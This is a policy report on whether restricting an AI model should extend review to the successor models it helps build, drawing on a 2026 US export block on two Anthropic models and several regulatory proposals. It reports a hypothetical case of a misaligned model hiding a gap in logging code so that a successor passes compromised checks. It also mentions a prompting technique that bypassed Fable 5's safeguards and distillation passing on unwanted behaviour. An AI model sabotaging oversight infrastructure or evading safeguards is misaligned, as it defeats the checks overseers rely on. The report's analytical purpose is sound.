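# Should restricting an AI model extend review to the models it helps build?

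## How one model helps build the next, and what a block can cover

Companies that develop large AI models use their existing models to build the next ones. A model may write code for its successor, produce text for it to learn from, run experiments and grade its answers. After a workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) reported in *When AI Builds AI* that the leading companies already work this way, and that their staff often use new models before the public can.

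Governments and developers have also begun to restrict particular models that they consider dangerous. In this report, a block is a restriction of this kind, a restricted model is a model under a block, and a successor is a later model that a restricted model helped build. Extended review means reviewing a successor because a restricted model helped build it, whatever the successor's own test results. Whether a block should lead to extended review depends first on what an earlier model does to help build a later one and on what the block forbids.

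### The steps of building a model

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Most developers keep the details private, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models, from one small enough for a phone to a flagship with 375 billion weights. The team released the training data, logs and seventeen code repositories along with the models.

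**Research ideas.** Research starts with an idea that might improve the model, such as a new arrangement of the network or a cheaper way to train it. People still do most of this step. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the work its researchers hand to AI agents into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and found that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The phases come from a list of more than sixty research tasks that Joe Kwon and two co-authors proposed (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

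Models can propose experiments, though, if someone else sets the goal. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes one trial, whose results the company published in April 2026. Anthropic asked agents running on its model Claude to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. However, humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

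**Code.** Someone then has to write the programs that prepare data, spread training over many chips and score the results. Models are strongest here, and at Anthropic Claude now writes most of the code the company adopts. An automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is adopted. Human review has become a bottleneck there, so a model may write the software that trains its successor and also do much of the checking.

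**Experiments.** Developers try ideas on small models first because the main run costs too much to repeat, but the small trials can mislead. When the K2 Team compared three mixtures of training data, it forecast that the one that did best in models with 1.5 billion weights would do worst at 32 billion. An earlier model can set up such trials, watch them for crashes and analyse the results. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting after another, isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix.

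**Training data.** The K2 flagship was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its smaller siblings on up to 22 trillion. About 10 trillion of the project's tokens were synthetic, meaning machine-generated. The team had two existing models, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, write out solutions with their reasoning for about 250 million maths problems. These solutions alone came to about 1.2 trillion tokens. The team did not check them against reference answers, arguing that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps.

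A successor can be trained on more of an earlier model's writing than any person will ever read. The earlier model may also belong to a different company, in a different country, that has no say in what the successor becomes.

**The main training run.** The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes pre-training as the stage in which the model's weights start at random values and the model works through the whole body of text, learning to predict each next token. This stage takes most of the computing power, and faults can interrupt it. The K2 flagship's loss, the measure of its prediction error, once jumped from about 0.9 to above 9 within forty steps of a restart, and the team had to stop the run. An earlier model can monitor training for such faults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company's researchers used its Codex coding agent to monitor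 and debug the training run for that release, and early versions of the new model helped train later ones.

**Later training with graded answers.** Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but few useful habits. Developers then reward outputs they want and penalise ones they don't, alternating this training with tests until the model meets its specification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this method reinforcement learning. The K2 Team trained a separate copy of its flagship in each of five areas, including web search and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in a practice environment, a verifier scored the outcome, and the training strengthened the behaviour that had succeeded.

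An earlier model can supply both the tasks a new model practices on and the grades it receives. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues convened, one company employee said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments, far more than he could have made himself. Developers also use language models at massive scale to grade solutions and filter training data. The grader matters a good deal because the new model learns to do what earns good grades and has no other standard at this stage.

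**Testing.** Developers test a model throughout development, and the K2 Team used test results to adjust later data and training before a final safety check. OpenAI's staff had early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex diagnose test results. At Anthropic, a Claude model judges whether another Claude model's coding session succeeded. The same earlier model may therefore have graded both a new model's training work and its tests.

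### Kinds of successor

The closest kind of successor is a new version made by further training the weights of a finished or half-finished model. The K2 Team, for example, trained five specialist copies from one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights). This is quick. All of the flagship's later training took 13.3 days of running time, and merging the five copies into one took minutes.

A distilled model has its own weights but acquires another model's abilities by learning from that model's outputs. The smallest K2 model learned this way from several teacher models at once in its final stage of training. Developers usually use distillation to give a small, cheap model the abilities of a large one.

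A fresh model starts from random weights, and the older model only helps by writing code, fixing crashed runs, proposing experiments or grading. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, draws a similar line between an AI system that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. In practice, the line between a distilled model and a fresh one is blurry. The larger K2 models started from random weights but were then trained on more than a trillion tokens of other models' reasoning. Whether that counts as help or inheritance is partly a matter of degree, and a rule that covered only models with shared weights would miss such cases. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to disclose how in-house models relate to public ones, including fine-tuned and distilled variants,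 so that outsiders can trace abilities and behaviour from one generation to the next.

A successor can in turn help build its own successor. This cycle is the development loop, and Ord calls the time it takes to go round once the generation time, which he puts at months or years for many such loops. Writers also call the cycle recursive self-improvement, but they differ on how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says nobody has reached that point yet. Ord applies it even where humans still do almost all the work, so his usage already covers ordinary development today.

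### Use inside the company

None of the steps above requires a customer. A developer can use a model internally months before releasing it, or never release it at all. This is usually called internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) uses the term broadly, covering temporary or permanent exclusive use, in legal, personnel or research departments, for small chores or long stretches of autonomous work. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic gave its staff snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the last part of the model's training.

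Charnock and colleagues object to defining internally deployed models by exclusive access, because a model on public sale can also do sensitive work inside the company that made it. They define these models by their tasks: AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core infrastructure. Their definition is more useful for the question of successors, since a model's contribution to the next one is the same whether or not customers can use it too. Outsiders also have very little information about internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation (2026)* argues that a company's internal choices determine what its later public systems can do, with no public scrutiny in between, though some laws have begun to touch on internal use.

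### What a block can forbid

A block can forbid public release, access by some users, use inside the company, or use in AI research, and a block on one of these may still allow others.

A ban on release alone would let a developer keep using the model to build its successors, because that work doesn't require a release. Staff could use the model on the company's own servers to write code and data for a successor, then switch to the successor and start on the one after. Something close to this has happened without a ban. Anthropic's own charts mark a period when its staff had Claude Mythos Preview and the public did not, and Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development".

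Blocks on some users are more varied. OpenAI uses a mild one. When its systems detect a request to GPT-5.3-Codex with elevated cyber risk, they may route it to an older model, and security researchers can apply for full access. The US government went much further on June 12, 2026. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that an export control directive suspended all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, the company had to switch both models off for every customer. Officials had reportedly found ways past the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic replied that the one technique it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

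The directive applied within the company, but it restricted people by nationality, regardless of what they were doing. As Anthropic describes it, the directive did not stop an American researcher there from using Mythos 5 to build the next model. It also did not restrict any of Anthropic's other models.

On August 7, 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a model still in training, might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required its researchers to run it only in higher-security environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. These figures cover experiments on Astra, not its use as an assistant, but they suggest that when a company restricts one model and leaves the rest alone, its researchers use the chips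 for other work.

A block on using a model for AI research would cover less than a block on all internal use, but it could have wider effects. Customers and the legal department might keep the model while the research teams lost it. No one imposed such a block in the cases above. It would need to define which work counts as AI research. The task list from Charnock and colleagues is one possible definition, though it would also include safety research.

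All four kinds of block stop a model from doing more work, but they leave in place the code it has already written and the data it has already produced.

### Model A and Model B

Suppose a developer is using one model, A, to help build another, B. B started from random weights. A has written part of B's training code, produced some of its training data and graded its answers during reinforcement learning. Then the government blocks A, and A stops working on B that day. Does B need review because a blocked model helped build it?

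The answer may depend on the triggering capability, the ability that caused the block. In one variant, the government blocked A for its skill at cyberattack. A may have helped build B without doing any hacking, and a program that shuffles training data works the same way whoever wrote it. It is harder to be sure whether data or grades from A passed the skill on to B. B may be as good at cyberattack as A, or no good at it, but evaluators can at least test for the skill directly.

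In the other variant, the government blocked A for its skill at AI research, and A had used that same skill to help build B. B may exist sooner as a result, or be a better researcher than A. If B is better, the block restricts the weaker model and leaves the stronger one unrestricted.

Few published proposals address this exact case, but the wider debate supports four views of it. The first is that regulators should judge B on its own abilities and safeguards, which fits Anthropic's stated support for giving government the power to block unsafe deployments on technical grounds. The second is that B needs review because A helped to build it, even if B's own tests find no problems. The third is that governments should limit the pace of AI-driven development, whichever models do the work. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government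 in July 2026 to prepare this option. The fourth is that developers should stay free to use AI in their research as they see fit.

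## First view: judge each model on its own abilities and safeguards

A regulator who takes the first view decides about Model B by testing B and checking the safeguards it will have on release, whether or not a restricted model helped build it. Anthropic published a detailed proposal along these lines in June 2026, the same month the US government restricted two of the company's models. Neither the company nor the government wrote much about successors, so readers mostly have to infer their positions from the rules they chose.

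### Why look only at the model itself

Whether a model does harm, for example by writing malware for an attacker, depends on its skill, its safeguards and who can use it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a regulator who knew only their ancestry could not have told them apart. But Anthropic put its strongest safeguards on Fable 5 and sold it to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

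Fairness between companies also supports this view. Suppose two companies build models with the same abilities and safeguards, but only the first company had help from a restricted model. If a regulator holds back the first company's model, the public still faces the same danger from the second company's model, and the second company gains customers for no good reason. The second company may also be in another country, where the regulator has no power to investigate which models helped build its model.

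Ancestry also becomes less informative as developers use more AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Reviewing every model that had help from AI would therefore cover nearly every new model. A supporter of extended review would answer that only help from a restricted model counts, which is a much smaller group. But that group may grow, because the strongest models are the most likely to be blocked and the ones researchers most want to use. If restricted model A helped build B, and B helps build C, then C has a restricted ancestor too, and after a few generations so does every model the company makes. Training data can also link models across companies, as when the K2 Team trained its models on text generated by Alibaba's and OpenAI's models. A regulator could stop the chain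 by counting only direct or substantial help, but would then need detailed records of which model did what.

An evaluator can test how well B can carry out cyberattacks without reconstructing two years of research. The same test will also catch a dangerous model that has no restricted ancestor.

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants qualified outsiders to test each model above a certain size, and the government to block or reverse the release of any that fails, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an unsafe plane. An inspector testing a wing doesn't need to know which software the engineers used to draw it. But the FAA also certifies aircraft manufacturers' production systems, so aviation regulators don't judge only the product.

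The main weakness of the first view is that it relies entirely on tests. If evaluators fail to bring out one of B's abilities, a regulator who ignores B's history has no other reason to look again.

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) addressed its *Advanced AI Framework* mainly to the US federal government. The framework's proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and automated research and development.

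Automated research differs from the other three risks on this list because a model that only does research harms nobody directly. Anthropic includes only research that could "accelerate or amplify" those three. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page with the same title as Amodei's essay, Anthropic says that AI systems are already automating AI development. So Anthropic accepts that a model can be dangerous because of what it helps to build, and it responds by testing the model that does the research. Evaluators would test B for its own research skill, but A's skill would not by itself be a reason to test B.

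Developers would publish the results in risk reports and system cards. A risk report, due at least every six months, would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model it uses internally. A system card would describe a particular model's abilities, risks and tests. Developers would have to publish a new card for the general release of any model that is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything they had deployed before, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A successor that is no more capable than its predecessors and just as well guarded would not need a new card, whichever model had helped build it.

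Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish a review.

Anthropic is less definite about enforcement. It offers "possible approaches" that legislators could combine, and says it is more confident about some parts of the framework than others. In the main version, a government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

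1. The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards working.

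The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could require the developer to restrict access to models already on the market.

Anthropic suggests several limits on this power. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with a fast track or temporary measures when a catastrophe seemed imminent. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. It would have to treat developers consistently, and they could challenge its decisions through expedited judicial review.

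Under these limits, an agency could not hold B back just because A had helped build it. Officials might suspect that A had passed a fault to B, but they could not act until B's developer or evaluator found B dangerous as deployed. The evaluator would have more freedom than the agency, because the developer would have to give reasonable answers to its relevant questions about the models. The evaluator could ask what A had contributed to B and test B harder as a result. A's role in building B could therefore still serve as evidence under Anthropic's scheme, though it would not trigger a review.

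### Equal standards and the bar on further models

Two of Anthropic's clauses are in tension. Under one of the limits, an agency must hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". It must not disadvantage a developer on grounds unrelated to "the model's evaluation record" or its dangerous capabilities. But one of the remedies is to forbid a developer to deploy "further covered models" until it has corrected its violations.

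Suppose a company has released model A, which is in violation, and now wants to release model B. A rival has a model with exactly the same abilities and safeguards as B. The agency can stop B but must allow the release of the rival's model, even though the two are equally safe.

One can reconcile the clauses by treating the bar as a penalty on the developer and keeping the standard for models the same for everyone. This makes sense for some violations, such as giving an evaluator too little time to examine A, because the public then has little reason to trust the company's evaluation of B either. It makes less sense if the violation is that A is dangerous, because B may have none of A's faults. Lawyers could also argue over whether "the model's evaluation record" means A's record or B's. Anthropic does not say which clause should prevail, but it offers both as options, so a legislature could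 choose one and drop the other.

Like extended review, the bar lets a problem with one model delay a later one, but it would apply to a different set of models. It would stop every new covered model from the same developer, including any that A did not help build, but would miss a model that another company had distilled from A. It would also end as soon as the developer had fixed A. Because the bar applies only to deployment, the developer could keep using A to build B while it lasted.

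### The executive order of June 2

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

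Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A company could ask whether a model it was still developing would qualify. If so, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

This applies the first view to a single ability. A model qualifies because of what it can do in cyber operations, regardless of which models helped build it or how skilled it is at AI research.

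Trump also included a disclaimer that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause leaves the existing legal powers of government departments intact. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

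### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Accounts of the next few days differ. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

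At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs an export licence it did not need before. Lutnick required a licence for any export of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or any foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The stated risk, Freifeld reported for Reuters, was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

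Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. One of the department's export regulations lets it require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence.

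Mayer Brown found this use of the law new in several ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions, it had also told companies that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export, but Lutnick treated remote use of a model as one. He also based a worldwide restriction on a rule tied to particular countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

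The order applied to Anthropic's own staff because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export. Permanent residents count as US persons for this purpose. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, the order therefore exempted employees with green cards but covered other non-citizens on the staff.

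*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its public statements covered customers and users but did not mention whether American employees kept using the models internally.

Anthropic objected that the government would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied the same standard to every company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other people could check it because they could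 get the rival models too.

If Anthropic is right, the government restricted one model for something that many unrestricted models could also do, the unequal treatment the first view is meant to prevent. Officials may have been less concerned with the flaws in the Amazon report than with the Mythos-level abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. A restriction on those grounds would still fit the first view, even if Anthropic disagreed with it, because it would be based on the model's own abilities and safeguards.

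It is hard to tell how carefully officials made that judgment. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this kind of assessment (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no other department had reviewed the order and none had needed to.

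On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. He allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use it again. The list included more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

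Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government could choose who used Mythos 5. For a few days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, although both run on the same underlying model.

On the same day, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. It did so at the government's request, whereas Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties.

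By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard classifier, a separate program that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, and it does not change Fable 5's weights. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

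Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both models. He based the decision on an evaluation of the risks "now presented by" them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on July 1.

The government had judged the same model twice in eighteen days and reached opposite conclusions. The main technical change Anthropic announced in between was the new classifier. This fits the first view, because better safeguards make a model safer to deploy whatever its origins. Anthropic's promises, some of them about models it had not yet released, may also have influenced Lutnick's decision.

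### What the order and the settlement meant for successors

In the passages of his June 12 letter that news outlets quoted, Lutnick named the models but set no threshold of ability and did not mention models that Mythos 5 might have helped build. Anthropic took the order to cover only Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and kept all its other models running.

On that reading, the order would not have covered a new model trained from random weights, even if Mythos 5 had written most of its code. It seems the order also would not have covered a model distilled from Mythos 5 and sold under another name, even if that model was just as good at finding vulnerabilities. A slightly retrained Mythos 5 is harder to classify, because one could call it either the same model or a new one.

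In those passages, Lutnick also did not address the code and training data that Mythos 5 had already produced. Foreign employees had to stop using the model, but it is unclear whether they could keep working with programs the model had already written. Mayer Brown noted that on a broad reading of the letter, Anthropic might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. On a narrow reading, the department was only trying to contain the two models' cyberattack abilities.

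Members of Congress wrote in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated June 18, that the action "concerned a single AI model" but raised important questions for the wider US industry. The block lasted eighteen days, which was too short to settle any of them, because Ord estimates that many development loops take months or years to complete.

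The lack of a rule on successors may also matter less than it seems, because the department could have sent another letter. The first one took effect within hours and needed no approval from other departments. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers do not follow the voluntary route. This works only if officials know that a dangerous successor exists. The tools also apply only to what counts as an export, so they might not reach a successor used only by American employees.

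The settlement went further than the order had. In his letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the "Covered Models". By June 30, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the commitment had grown to apply to releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models".

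Lutnick's quoted words do not include a right of early access to those future models, but Anthropic made a separate promise in a post the same day. It said it would give government partners expanded early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The partners could run their own tests before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.

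The settlement led to government review of later models, but not because Mythos 5 had helped build them. Under Anthropic's promise, a successor qualifies if it advances the frontier in a relevant area, whether or not Mythos 5 helped build it. Lutnick's phrase "future models" is broader and could include everything Anthropic releases from now on, but it would still group models by developer rather than by which models helped build them. One could call the settlement a negotiated form of extended review only in the loose sense that a block on one model led to closer scrutiny of later ones.

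Part of the promise covered existing practice. Before the June block, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five leading US developers were already giving CAISI access to models before release. Anthropic described its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals.

The penalty for breaking the commitments had changed. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that, in the June 30 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. A dispute over a future model might therefore bring back the restrictions on Fable 5, even if Fable 5 was as safe as before. This is similar to the bar on further models in Anthropic's own proposal, except that here a later model could affect an earlier one. Spencer Fane pointed out that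 the detailed terms remain undisclosed, and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing controls and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

The same secrecy has continued under the executive order. The companies at a White House meeting in August agreed to the voluntary framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public does not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Some secrecy about cyber tests is reasonable, since a detailed benchmark could help attackers. But without the thresholds, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat equally capable models alike, and a company with a restricted model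 cannot easily show that a rival's is just as dangerous.

Independent testing could make up for some of this if developers agreed to it. In September, Anthropic declined to let a leading British AI safety institute test its latest model. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that there were fears in the UK that only the US government would be able to review frontier models in future.

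## Second view: extend review to the models a restricted model helped build

A regulator who takes the second view treats a block on Model A as a reason to review Model B too. B's developer would have to hold it back from release or internal use until a reviewer had checked what A contributed. B might pass quickly, but clean test results would not exempt it from review.

### Why the block might need to follow A's work

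A ban on releasing A leaves the developer free to use A in-house, and companies' in-house models are often well ahead of their public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton measured this gap day by day using the evaluation group METR's chart of Anthropic's models. Between late February and late September 2026, the best model most Anthropic staff could use led the best public one by an average of about 5 points on the chart's capability index. The average rises to 5.4 points if Fable 5 is counted as unavailable to the public for the weeks it was off the market, because blocking public access widens the gap.

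The in-house version may also have weaker safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

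In June 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Thomas Woodside, who works on AI policy, warned that the power to block models proposed in Anthropic's framework might not cover internal use. Greenblatt thinks most of the risk comes from internal use.

The framework's wording could support either reading of "deployment". Anthropic lets an agency act when a developer's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and elsewhere it refers to models that a developer "deploys internally". Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes a model's development, storage and use. But it requires a system card only when a model goes on general release, and a court might well read "deployment of further covered models" to mean release. Even if deployment includes internal use, an agency could stop A from working inside the company but would have no particular power over the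 work A had already put into B.

While A stays in use, it can help produce a successor, B, with the same ability. Suppose the government blocks A for its skill at cyberattack. The developer's staff could still have A write practice tasks in finding software flaws and grade B's attempts at them. Later training can be finished in about two weeks, as the K2 Team's was. The block would then apply to only one of two models with the same skill.

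*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with data about workers. A worker's correction can be logged, added to a training set, used to tune a model and then passed on to a distilled successor. The paper points out that requiring a company to delete its logs after ninety days does little about a model it tuned on those logs in week two. Blocking only A likewise does little about the models A helped build.

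A's faults may also reach B without anyone noticing. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* that distillation can transfer a model's unwanted behaviour even after developers filter out the obvious examples. A can do damage through ordinary engineering too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a hypothetical case at Google DeepMind, which uses AI to help build and evaluate the safety systems meant to constrain AI. A misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) makes a small change to the company's infrastructure code, such as an exception that leaves a gap in the logs. Staff trust the change without checking it closely. Months later, the company evaluates a successor model against the compromised standards and deploys it.

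Finally, a developer could avoid a block by releasing a new version. The Commerce Department's order of June 12 named particular models, so a company in Anthropic's position might retrain one slightly, rename it and argue that the order no longer applied. A model's name is a poor guide to what it contains. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the network company Cisco showing that a country-of-origin label can hide which earlier models a product depends on and what behaviour it inherited from them.

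Most of this argument supports earlier testing more than it supports extended review. If a regulator tested every strong model before its developer could use it internally, it would catch a renamed copy of A, or a successor with A's hacking skill, without tracing B's ancestry. Hidden faults are harder to catch this way. If A wrote B's tests or graded its training, a clean result for B is partly A's work, and the evaluator needs B's history to know that. So the case for extended review depends mainly on how often faults pass from one model to the next and how often tests miss them.

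### Proposals that come close

Several writers want review before internal use. The most detailed plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The group defines "deployment" to include internal use, which removes the ambiguity in Anthropic's text. The blueprint also lists automated AI research as a separate risk, whereas Anthropic counts only research that could worsen the other dangers on its list.

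Under the blueprint, senior officials could order an emergency halt to a model's development, internal use or release. Government examiners would check each developer's safety practices, and an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt an extra examination. If an employee reported that A had tampered with B's training, examiners could investigate B's history. But the group wants all standards "rooted in model capabilities and operational conduct", not in supposed capabilities, and a rule that held B back purely because A helped build it would be hard to reconcile with that.

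annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a fixed wait. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The wait would apply to any model family with a version substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. B would therefore have to wait if it was a large step up, whether or not A had helped.

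This view can also draw on sources that address the act of building models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that an international group of scientists proposed in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. That red line would apply to A's work on B even without a block, although the paper adds that nobody has settled what meaningful approval would involve. Pistillo cites a national security memorandum in which President Biden told the Commerce Department to focus on testing for several dangerous abilities, including the ability to automate the development of other models with those abilities.

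Others want better records of which models built which. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a machine-readable log of each released model's training lineage, with enough detail to reproduce the run and a note of who approved it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to report confidentially to the government every quarter on how far they have automated their research, and to report material changes within four business days. DiMolfetta (2026) covered this proposal in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

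None of these papers proposes making a block on A a reason to review B. Their proposals would let a regulator inspect the company and give it the records to see what A did. Anyone who wants to extend review to B has to decide which successors the rule should cover.

### Four versions of the rule

A copies rule would cover only models fine-tuned or distilled from A. A contribution rule would cover any model to which A materially contributed. A developer bar would hold back all the developer's later models until the developer had fixed the fault in A. A research ban would forbid the developer from using A in AI research while the block lasted, but would not require a review of B. The table shows how each would apply to five kinds of model.

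| Model | Copies rule | Contribution rule | Developer bar | Research ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, slightly retrained and renamed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Depends on whether further training counts as use |
| A model the same company distilled from A | Covered | Covered | Covered | Affected only if it still needs A's outputs |
| B, with new weights but A's code, data and grades | Covered only if the data counts as distillation | Covered | Covered | Loses A's help from the day of the block |
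| A later model from the same company, built without A | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not affected |
| Another company's model distilled from A | Covered, if the law reaches that company | Covered, if the law reaches that company | Not covered | Not affected |

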